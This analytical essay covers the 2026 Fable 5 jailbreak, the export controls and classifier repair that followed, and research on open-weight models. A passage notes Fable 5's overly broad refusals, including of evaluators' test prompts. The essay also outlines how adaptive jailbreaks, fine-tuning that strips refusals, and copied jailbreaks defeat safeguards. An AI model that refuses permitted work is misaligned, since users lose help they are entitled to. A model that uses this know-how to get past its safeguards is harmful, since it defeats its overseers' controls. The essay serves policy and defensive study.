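| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury Secretary about the jailbreak |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
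| 26 June | The government lets a list of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what its researchers had found. The government learned of the jailbreak almost by accident, when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

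According to an Anthropic source, officials told the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June to take the models down within 90 minutes, but gave no details of the threat. The formal order arrived at 5.21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m. Anthropic could withdraw them from all users less than five hours after the order because it controlled them centrally, which is also what lets a developer repair a model for every user.

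Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the order as a letter telling Anthropic alone that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, including those living in the United States or employed by Anthropic. The order did not ban the models outright, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut everyone out.

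### How long the repair took

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July. The repair may have taken much less time, but Anthropic's timeline gives no date for the finished classifier. The best evidence comes from an unnamed US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The official said Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning further changes. The National Security Agency disagreed, as did the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. Anthropic made more fixes, and the heads of various agencies gradually approved them.

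The first engineers had reached Washington by 14 June. If they already had a repair with them, it took only a few days, but the official does not say when Anthropic made its claim. The version that satisfied the government took longer. Anthropic described it in public on 30 June, 21 days after the launch and 18 days after the order, so the repair took three weeks at most.

Part of the legal delay came from negotiating terms with the government rather than from the classifier. Such negotiations take time even when the engineering is complete. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting on a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, say that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for current and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

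The partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June does not help establish when Fable 5 was repaired. Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick found appropriate safeguards in place, but his decision covered only named organisations, and the model they were getting had fewer safeguards than Fable 5.

The controls were also much easier to impose than to lift. The official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed these controls and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Lifting them involved several agencies and, one source told Axios, scores of meetings.

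The order could have shortened or lengthened the repair. Anthropic had a strong reason to hurry while its best public model was off the market. But without the order, it could have deployed an early version of the repair and improved it later. The biology revision took "several weeks" with no order in force, so it may be a better guide to the pace of careful retraining, though not of an emergency repair.

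### How serious the finding was

The government argued that the jailbreak gave access to abilities too dangerous for general release. Officials say in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of his letter seen by Reuters.

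Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. One source told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports a similar complaint that Anthropic at first refused to act because it did not consider the issue real. A source close to the company denied that it had refused.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It had led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

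Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws, read the Amazon paper after Anthropic shared it with her. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used publicly known flaws and others they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but helped repair the code, and the researchers needed several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, because people who fix software need to find the fault and check that the repair holds. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the paper discussed no new flaws in real code.

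More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* summarises their argument that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws but not uniquely good. The signatories could judge how good the models were from their own work. But Moussouris acknowledges that they had not read the Amazon paper, so the number of signatories is weak evidence about the jailbreak.

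The evidence favours the narrower view. Anthropic named the models it had compared, while the officials making the broader claim gave no example of anything Fable 5 had done that other models could not. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the matter down, and it chose the outside expert who saw the paper. Calling the finding routine defensive work is also a little generous, because Anthropic's own list of cybersecurity uses puts writing exploits in the high-risk group that Fable 5 is supposed to block, although Moussouris's account suggests that people did part of the exploit writing by hand.

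The test on known and planted flaws showed that the jailbreak gave no advantage in those cases, but it did not show whether the same approach would have helped Fable 5 find a harder flaw that other models miss.

The government had reasons for concern besides the jailbreak, so the harshness of its order is a poor measure of how serious the jailbreak was. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also learned that Mythos was available to a foreign telecommunications company they suspected of links to China.

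### A scale for ranking jailbreaks

Much of this dispute was about how to rank a finding, and the industry had no common standard. Anthropic is developing a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

| What the scale measures | A low score means | A high score means |
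|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores sets a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a single answer revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the jailbreak could be combined with others, or if no repair was likely soon. For the worst cases, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

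A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. On Anthropic's account, the jailbreak in the Amazon finding would get that rating, because other models did equally well. On the officials' account, it would have scored near the top for capability gain. With the scale, both sides could have seen exactly where they disagreed, but they would still have needed someone they both trusted to run the comparison. Anthropic also drafted the scale after the dispute, so a low score would not be independent support for its position.

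The scale leaves out the harm a repair may do to other users. Anthropic considered the Amazon finding minor but repaired it anyway, and the model stayed off the market until the government was satisfied.

### What the repair cost other users

The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for this increase.

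Because nearly all requests are harmless, even a low false-positive rate can affect many people. In an invented example, 100 of every million coding requests are attacks, and a classifier catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of harmless requests. It stops 99 attacks and blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for each attack stopped. A small change in the false-positive rate can therefore matter more to most users than a small change in the number of missed attacks.

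Fable 5 was already strict before the repair. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* illustrates how broad its filters were with the question "What is protein?" *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had chosen this wide safety margin partly as a buffer against jailbreaks, since someone who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the requests inside the margin, not the dangerous ones beyond it. Anthropic classes the Amazon jailbreak as one of these minor cases. The buffer works only if the company can tolerate some minor jailbreaks. If it has to block every one, it must keep widening the margin, and more requests from ordinary users will fall inside it.

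Moussouris had warned that a repair would weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that it did, because coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. Most of the organisations affected will never qualify for Mythos 5, while attackers can use other models. Without a figure for the extra false positives, it is hard to tell how much work the repair disrupted, but Anthropic agrees with her that coding and debugging were affected.

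A developer can also narrow a safeguard centrally. At launch, Fable 5 blocked nearly all biology questions, because Anthropic thought the model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The company released the model with a crude classifier and refined it later, rather than delay the release by weeks or months to build a more precise one. The revision of 7 August, 59 days after launch, cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

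People asking about lab results or symptoms benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional researchers gained less. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but it gives no before-and-after figure for missed attacks. The 85% measures only the gain in convenience, so readers can't use it to judge whether the model remained equally safe.

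Tank designers had to decide how thick the armour would be before production began. Anthropic, by contrast, widened one of Fable 5's safeguards in June and narrowed another in August without changing the model itself.

### Whether a repair stops related attacks

The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic had already studied. An attacker who knows a technique no longer works will change it, so a repair is much more useful if it also stops close variations.

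*Rapid Response* (2024) tested how well defences adapt after seeing a few examples of a new jailbreak. The simplest defence looked for patterns in the text. Another compared each new prompt with known attacks using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two others used an AI guard model, one by showing it the examples and the other by retraining it on them. Every method reduced the success of the original attacks and of unseen variants, and more examples improved the results. But the text patterns and embeddings lost more of their effectiveness on the variants than the guard models did.

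This suggests that retraining a classifier can stop some attacks in a family. It does not show that the protection would last, because a variant of a known strategy is easier to stop than an attack that someone keeps revising against the repaired system.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports an even better result. Its small add-on reduced the success rate of three known types of jailbreak from 100% to 0% on a sample of 100 harmful behaviours. However, the unpatched model had no safety training, which left a lot of room for improvement. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks defeated defences that had scored nearly perfectly on fixed tests, so the 0% may not hold against such attacks.

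Repairs can also be too narrow. *Patcher* (2026) warns that when a model has a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted to switch off its safeguards, retraining on a single reported case tends to suppress that case but leave the trigger in place, so the problem comes back in other contexts. An ordinary jailbreak has no planted trigger, but if a developer trains only on the prompts in a report, other versions of the jailbreak could similarly keep working.

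Anthropic says its new classifier targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. This should block more variations of the attack than a filter for particular wordings, because different prompts can lead to the same behaviour. Targeting behaviour also helps to explain the extra false positives, since users with harmless aims ask for similar help. Moussouris argues that no repair could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing software.

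Other ways past Fable 5's safeguards may have remained after its return. Notebookcheck's *Fable 5 still helps plan cyberattacks after its big comeback, researcher claims* (2026) reports an independent researcher's claim that the model helped to plan an attack when the request took a different form. One person's claim is weak evidence, and even if true it would not contradict the 99% figure, which applies only to Amazon's technique. UK AISI saw the same problem on a larger scale with GPT-5.6, finding new universal jailbreaks after each round of repairs.

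According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan mention, officials in mid-June wanted safeguards that nobody could get past. Anthropic thinks such safeguards are probably impossible for any AI model. The government eventually accepted a repair that fell short of that, along with promises about how Anthropic would handle future jailbreaks.

A later update can also undo some of the progress. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran the same automated attacks on three models. Fable 5 resisted them much better than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 lost most of that improvement. The weak points also moved to different kinds of request. The study does not show that Amazon's technique started working again.

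Developers can reduce this risk by rerunning old attacks after every change, which software engineers call regression testing. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists regression testing for safety as an open problem. It recommends treating every model update as a possible change to security, since a defence that worked at launch may weaken later. An update that weakens a hosted model's safeguards weakens them for all its users at once, whereas a faulty batch of armour plate affected only the tanks built with it.

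### Reporting a jailbreak to the developer

A developer can't begin a repair until it hears about the problem. Amazon was Anthropic's partner and a major investor, and its chief executive could speak to the Treasury Secretary the same day. Independent researchers have no such access. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that these researchers often have no safe way to report a jailbreak.

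OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids researchers to discuss even repaired jailbreaks without permission. It is unclear whether they may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

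Barton-Cooper had tried one of the alternatives in October 2025, when he emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and included partly redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Testing a model may also break the company's rules, so researchers who report what they find could face legal trouble. Companies have a reason to ignore reports, because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them later.

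Both authors have a stake in this. Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But the exclusions and secrecy rules they describe are in the companies' own terms. Google defends its position by saying that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks, though results on known strategies can't support that much confidence.

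The main exception is the channel that Anthropic opened for Fable 5's cybersecurity jailbreaks after the dispute. Anyone can report a jailbreak through it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected companies and publish the finding once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to outside pressure on Anthropic. They point out that the company's rules for jailbreaks involving those weapons are much stricter, even though the danger is at least as great.

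They propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, rank them by a common standard, and warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies. Researchers could publish after giving developers a reasonable time to make repairs. The CERT Coordination Center has provided a similar service for ordinary software since 1988, and in July 2026 university researchers released a tool that sends it reports about AI. The clearing house would also publish how long each model's developer took to fix reported jailbreaks. With those figures, one could tell whether three weeks was fast or slow for a repair like Fable 5's.

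## Copies that a central repair cannot reach

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 reached every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people who already have the old one can keep using it, and anyone who wants the unsafe behaviour has a reason to. Crews in older tanks, by contrast, would gladly have taken better plate if the factories could have supplied it.

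According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up monitoring, classifiers, user bans and the option of withdrawing the model. The loss is permanent, because people can copy the files, pass them on and run them on private machines. But an organisation can also run an open-weight model without sending its data to anyone, and no government order can switch that model off overnight, the way one did with Fable 5.

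The main safeguard that travels with a downloaded copy is refusal training, since it is part of the weights.

### Whether refusals survive retraining

Anyone who has a model's weights can change its behaviour by training it further. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, measured how well refusals survive such tampering. They modified 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, eight of which were forms of retraining. For each combination of model and method, they searched 40 settings for the most damaging one. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific and convincing help. A result counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities poses little danger.

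Every model failed, with a worst score above 0.74. Retraining on harmless material also weakened refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own business may damage the safeguards by accident. Two larger models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, were no more resistant, although the leading open-weight models are many times larger.

Some of the 21 models had extra training meant to make their refusals hard to remove. The most successful method, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it had already cut the model's score on the general test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any tampering. Another method, Booster, reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack on one model, but no version of it kept the score below 0.82 against the full attack. Designers of such methods have often reported resistance to thousands of steps of retraining, but other testers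 have confirmed several hundred at most, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite. Designers of safeguards for hosted models also overestimated their defences when they relied on fixed lists of prompts.

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. UK AISI reports early evidence that this can remove harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but considers it unclear how precisely it works. Someone who wanted to misuse a filtered model would have to supply the missing knowledge, which refusal training leaves in the model. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because finding software flaws is hard to separate from general programming skill.

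The Chinese developer Z.ai faced this problem with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is strong at hacking. In August the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) then found that simple techniques got past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, so the comparison needs some caution, but the TamperBench results would lead us to expect weak safeguards in an open-weight model. UK AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of earlier open-weight models.

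### Filters that an operator can add

A company that runs an open-weight model for its own customers can put filters around it. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) reports tests of several filters on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In these tests, spotlighting marks the user's whole message as text to process, not obey. A "self-reminder" adds a note after the message about the model's safety obligations. The layered defence uses both, then has the model reread its answer in a fresh conversation and withhold it if it looks harmful.

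The table gives the share of 300 harmful tasks on which the attack succeeded, first with one fixed prompt per task and then with up to ten adaptive attempts.

| Defence | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, fixed | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

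Having the model reread its answer gave most of the added protection. On Qwen, the two added instructions alone would have let through 18.3% of the fixed prompts, compared with 9.7% once the model also checked its answers. Qwen and Llama probably differ because they are not equally good at detecting harm in their own writing.

The layered defence also raised the rate of wrongful refusals on 250 harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Ordinary requests would trigger far fewer refusals. The answer check caused only 16 of Qwen's 49 wrongful refusals and 4 of Llama's 64, so an operator might do better with the check and fewer added instructions, though Bayoumi and colleagues did not test that combination.

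The first design saved effort by protecting only the requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Any system that begins with a lightweight screen, as Anthropic's does, cannot detect harmful requests that the screen misses.

These filters protect an operator from its customers, but they can't stop someone who downloads the model to misuse it, because that person decides whether to run the filters.

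### How many months open-weight models trail

If open-weight models were far weaker than hosted ones, their lack of safeguards would matter less. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the gap. It takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, since Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score at the start of September. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so any figure depends on the date it was measured. At release, other major open-weight models were between 71 and 175 days behind.

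The average lag between open and closed models is steadier. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, uses the group's own index of general ability and puts the average lag between January and the end of May at four months, slightly more than in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The best closed models manage tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so the lag is 5.5 × log₂ 1.74, or about 4.4 months.

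For safeguards against hacking, how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability matters more than how far they lag in general ability. UK AISI tested the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and nearly seven months earlier on the networks. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The US government's testers reached a similar result in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on an Epoch AI index of hacking ability.

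| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December 2026 | Raschka |
| General | Best since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Long tasks | Best by September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | CAISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months | UK AISI |
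| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |

Public tests may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. UK AISI suggests that trailing developers may tune their models more heavily for well-known tests. None of these methods can count the models that closed developers have not released, either. A reasonable central estimate of the lag is four months for general ability and four to seven for hacking, though the true lags are more likely to be longer than shorter.

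### Safeguards as delay

A safeguard on a hosted model can keep an ability from attackers only until an unguarded model has it or someone jailbreaks the hosted one. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations because it could build sophisticated attacks on its own. Z.ai planned to release the weights of GLM-5.3, which has strong abilities of the same kind, at the end of August, between four and five months after Anthropic's announcement.

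UK AISI argues that such a delay is still valuable. Building a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year, so nobody can make sure that every capable model has good safeguards. But strong safeguards on the leading models can give defenders time to strengthen their systems after they learn of an ability and before attackers can use it cheaply. This period is sometimes called an "adaptation buffer". According to Fasano and colleagues, the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

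After a flaw is found, someone must write a fix and users must install it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee et al., 2026) examines the time between those two steps. Firefox's developers publish the corrected code before the update reaches users, and the correction can reveal where the flaw was. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Fixing more flaws therefore gives attackers more material to exploit unless the updates also reach users quickly.

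A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments rely less on guardrails and export bans and do more to secure their own systems and those of companies.

UK AISI would agree about securing those systems, so the disagreement is over whether a few months of delay are worth the drawbacks of safeguards. That depends on what has to change in the meantime. Four to seven months is ample time to fix a browser that updates itself, but probably far too short for a hospital to replace old equipment or for researchers to develop a new vaccine. The delay helps only defenders who can use the stronger model. If Moussouris is right that Fable 5's repaired classifier slows down people who fix software, they lose part of the time the safeguard gains them.

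The case for delay is stronger over several generations of models. Each new ability reaches hosted models first, so defenders can keep a lead of some months while the lag persists. But Mozilla's figures suggest it may not last. It finds that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in less than a year. Epoch AI, however, found that the gap had slightly widened.

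### Copying an attack

A factory had to make each anti-tank rifle, and two men had to carry it to the front and keep their nerve as a tank approached. Putting twice as many rifles into action took about twice the steel, labour and men. With a jailbreak, whoever finds it does nearly all the work, and everyone else can copy the text. UK AISI's testers, for example, took hours to invent a new jailbreak but only minutes to apply a public one.

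Open weights make copying easier still. Once one person has removed a model's refusals, others can download the altered copy and never need a jailbreak. They still have to pay for computing, but UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost only $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the hosted Claude models of similar ability.

However, a copied jailbreak may not work on a different model. Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and tried each once on Llama behind the same defence. Only 7% succeeded. The German rifle, by contrast, could pierce the front plate of every mark of British heavy tank. The study used small models and prompts written for single tasks, so a universal jailbreak made by experts might transfer better.

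### What the operator of a hosted model can see

Since jailbreaks transfer poorly between models, an attacker usually has to practise on the model they want to break. If that model is hosted, every attempt goes to the developer, who can keep a record. The German army, by contrast, could fire at a captured tank as often as it liked without the British learning anything.

Bayoumi and colleagues' results give an idea of how many traces an attacker leaves. Against the layered defence on Qwen, the attacker succeeded on 135 of 300 tasks and failed ten times on each of the other 165. That is 1,650 failures, or about 12 per success, not counting failures that came before a success. On Llama there were 35 successes and at least 2,650 failures, or about 76 per success. With no defence on Qwen, there were about 3.5 failures per success. A stronger filter therefore blocks more attacks and gives the operator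 more evidence, although some failed attempts would look harmless in a log.

Closing accounts could also take away most of what attackers gain from repeated attempts, as long as a banned user cannot open another account. In these tests, the attacker's first attempt did about as well as a fixed prompt, and its advantage came from later attempts. Limiting the number of attempts is more promising than hiding the model's replies, which reduced the attacker's successes only from 48 to 41 in a sample of 100 tasks on the defended Qwen.

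Copying undermines this advantage, because someone who receives a working jailbreak doesn't need to fail first and may never set off an alarm. But the more widely a jailbreak circulates, the more likely the developer is to find it and block it for everyone. A jailbreak for a hosted model is therefore most useful to an attacker who shares it with few people and uses it sparingly. Attackers who use open-weight models don't have this reason for secrecy, since nobody can repair the copies they already have.

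## Whether the wartime pace of adaptation carries over to AI

A developer can repair a hosted model within weeks, but nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so AI safeguards do not adapt at a single pace. Claim (b) requires only that the gaps between steps follow some regular pattern, such as shrinking at a steady rate, and that the pattern be the same in both contests. The tank war provides three gaps, of 208, 57 and 392 days, and research on insurgent attacks provides a formula for checking whether they follow a trend.

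### The progress curve

People who repeat a task usually get faster at it, and a progress curve describes how much faster. Such curves come from the study of factory work. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, applied one to the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. For each province, they listed the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier, measured the gaps between those days, and fitted this formula:

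τₙ = τ₁ × n^(−b)

The first gap is τ₁, the nth gap is τₙ, and b sets how quickly the gaps shrink. If the first gap is 100 days, the fourth is 50 days when b is 0.5 and 25 days when b is 1. The gaps stay the same if b is zero and grow if b is negative.

The provinces' values of b were widely scattered around 0.5. To explain this, Johnson and his co-authors imagined a race in which each coin toss either adds one step to the insurgents' lead over the army or takes one away. After n tosses, the size of the lead is typically about √n steps. If fatal days become more frequent in proportion to the lead, the gaps between them shrink as 1/√n, so b is 0.5. In this model, b would stay near zero if the army countered every new tactic and rise to 1 or more if it countered none. In Iraq, the gaps began to lengthen at about the time of the American troop surge, so b turned negative.

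Johnson and colleagues also found that provinces with a long first gap tended to have a high b (b = 0.91 × log₁₀ τ₁ − 1.25, R² = 0.9). They used this relation to predict fatal days years ahead using only the first gap, and even their worst predictions had the right order of magnitude. But part of the relation may be an artefact, because the two quantities are the slope and starting height of the same fitted line, and a line that starts too high must fall more steeply to pass through the later points.

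The version published in Science that July, also by Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), extended the pattern to terrorist groups worldwide and soon drew criticism. *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, objected that the Afghan data covered 440 fatal roadside bombs, when soldiers had found or set off at least 21,000. The study also left out civilians, whose support both sides were fighting for, and rejected rival explanations largely by looking at charts. Johnson and his co-authors left out non-fatal attacks because these happened almost every day, so the gaps between them were always about one day and could not shrink. Even so, a curve fitted to 2% of the bombs may be a poor guide to the rest.

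Another objection is that the size of a group might explain the timing of its attacks better than learning does, as the computer scientist Aaron Clauset told Scientific American (*Terrorists Get Better with Practice*). In earlier work, *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009), he and Gleditsch studied attacks from 1968 to 2008 and found that attacks help a group to grow and growth leads to more attacks. Johnson (2011), in *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events*, replied that all the recent critiques had fundamental flaws. But the dates of attacks alone cannot show which explanation is right, because ten bombers who improve with practice can produce the same dates as a group that grows from ten bombers to a hundred.

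### Fitting the curve to the tank war

Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, log τₙ = log τ₁ − b log n, with slope −b, so a rising line means the gaps grew. The table shows the result for the three wartime gaps and for two other ways of dating them.

| Gaps in days | Slope | Standard error | 95% range of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208, 57, 392 | +0.31 | 1.74 | −21.8 to +22.4 |
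| 208, 57, 337 | +0.19 | 1.64 | −20.7 to +21.1 |
| 208, 261, 337 | +0.43 | 0.08 | −0.6 to +1.4 |

The slope in the top row is positive, but its range is so wide that the data show no trend in either direction. Any two points fit a straight line exactly, so with three points only one is left to show how far the data stray from it. The 95% range therefore extends 12.7 standard errors on each side of the estimate, compared with about two in a large sample. A slope of +22 would make the second gap about four million times as long as the first. A forecast of the next gap made from this line in July 1918 would have been 214 days, with a 95% range from less than a second to longer than the age of the universe.

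The 392-day gap ends when the British captured an anti-tank rifle at Hamel. Using the rifle's production date, 10 May 1918, instead shortens the gap to 337 days and brings the slope closer to zero. Some accounts say the rifle was already in service in April, and using a date in that month would bring the slope even closer to zero.

The bottom row also replaces the 57 days from Bullecourt to Messines with the 261 days from the British order for 1,000 tanks to their arrival in battle. The gaps now grow steadily, and the line accounts for 97% of the variation in their logarithms. This is still weak evidence of a trend, because the 95% range includes zero and three gaps in random order would run from shortest to longest one time in six. The trend also depends on a choice of dates that someone could easily make after seeing the result.

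The relation between b and τ₁ from Afghanistan predicts the gaps no better. With a τ₁ of 208 days, it gives a b of 0.86, so the next two gaps should have been about 115 and 81 days. They were 57 and 392 days. Nobody designed the relation for tanks, so this result doesn't show how well it works in Afghanistan, but it gives no reason to extend the relation to a war between two armies.

A bigger problem is that the three gaps mix two sides, while a progress curve describes one side getting better at one task. The Germans were attacking the armour in the first and third gaps, and the British were defending it in the second. The two German gaps, 208 and 392 days, give a b of −0.91, but a line through two points always fits perfectly, so there is no way to estimate the error. The British have only one gap, which cannot show a trend.

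Johnson warned Scientific American that the curve fails where opposing armies line up to fight at predetermined times. Tank warfare in 1917 was fairly close to that, because British headquarters chose the days on which tanks attacked. The Germans could not have shortened the 147 days in which no tanks fought in France, however fast they learned.

### Expert hours, calendar days and legal orders

Adding AI figures to the three wartime gaps would give a longer series, but the clocks start and stop at different events.

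| Figure | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| 57 days (tanks) | K bullets pierce tanks at Bullecourt | The Mark IV first fights |
| Over 7 hours (unnamed AI model) | Testers begin work | They have a universal jailbreak |
| 19 days (Claude Fable 5) | The model goes offline | The model returns |
| 4–7 months (hacking ability) | A closed model reaches a given ability | An open-weight model matches it |

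Converting expert hours into a date requires knowing how many people were trying and how much of their time they spent on it. Fitting a progress curve to the rise from ten minutes to seven hours would also be misleading. The attackers took longer because their task had become harder, but the curve would show them rapidly getting slower at the same task, with a b of about −5.4.

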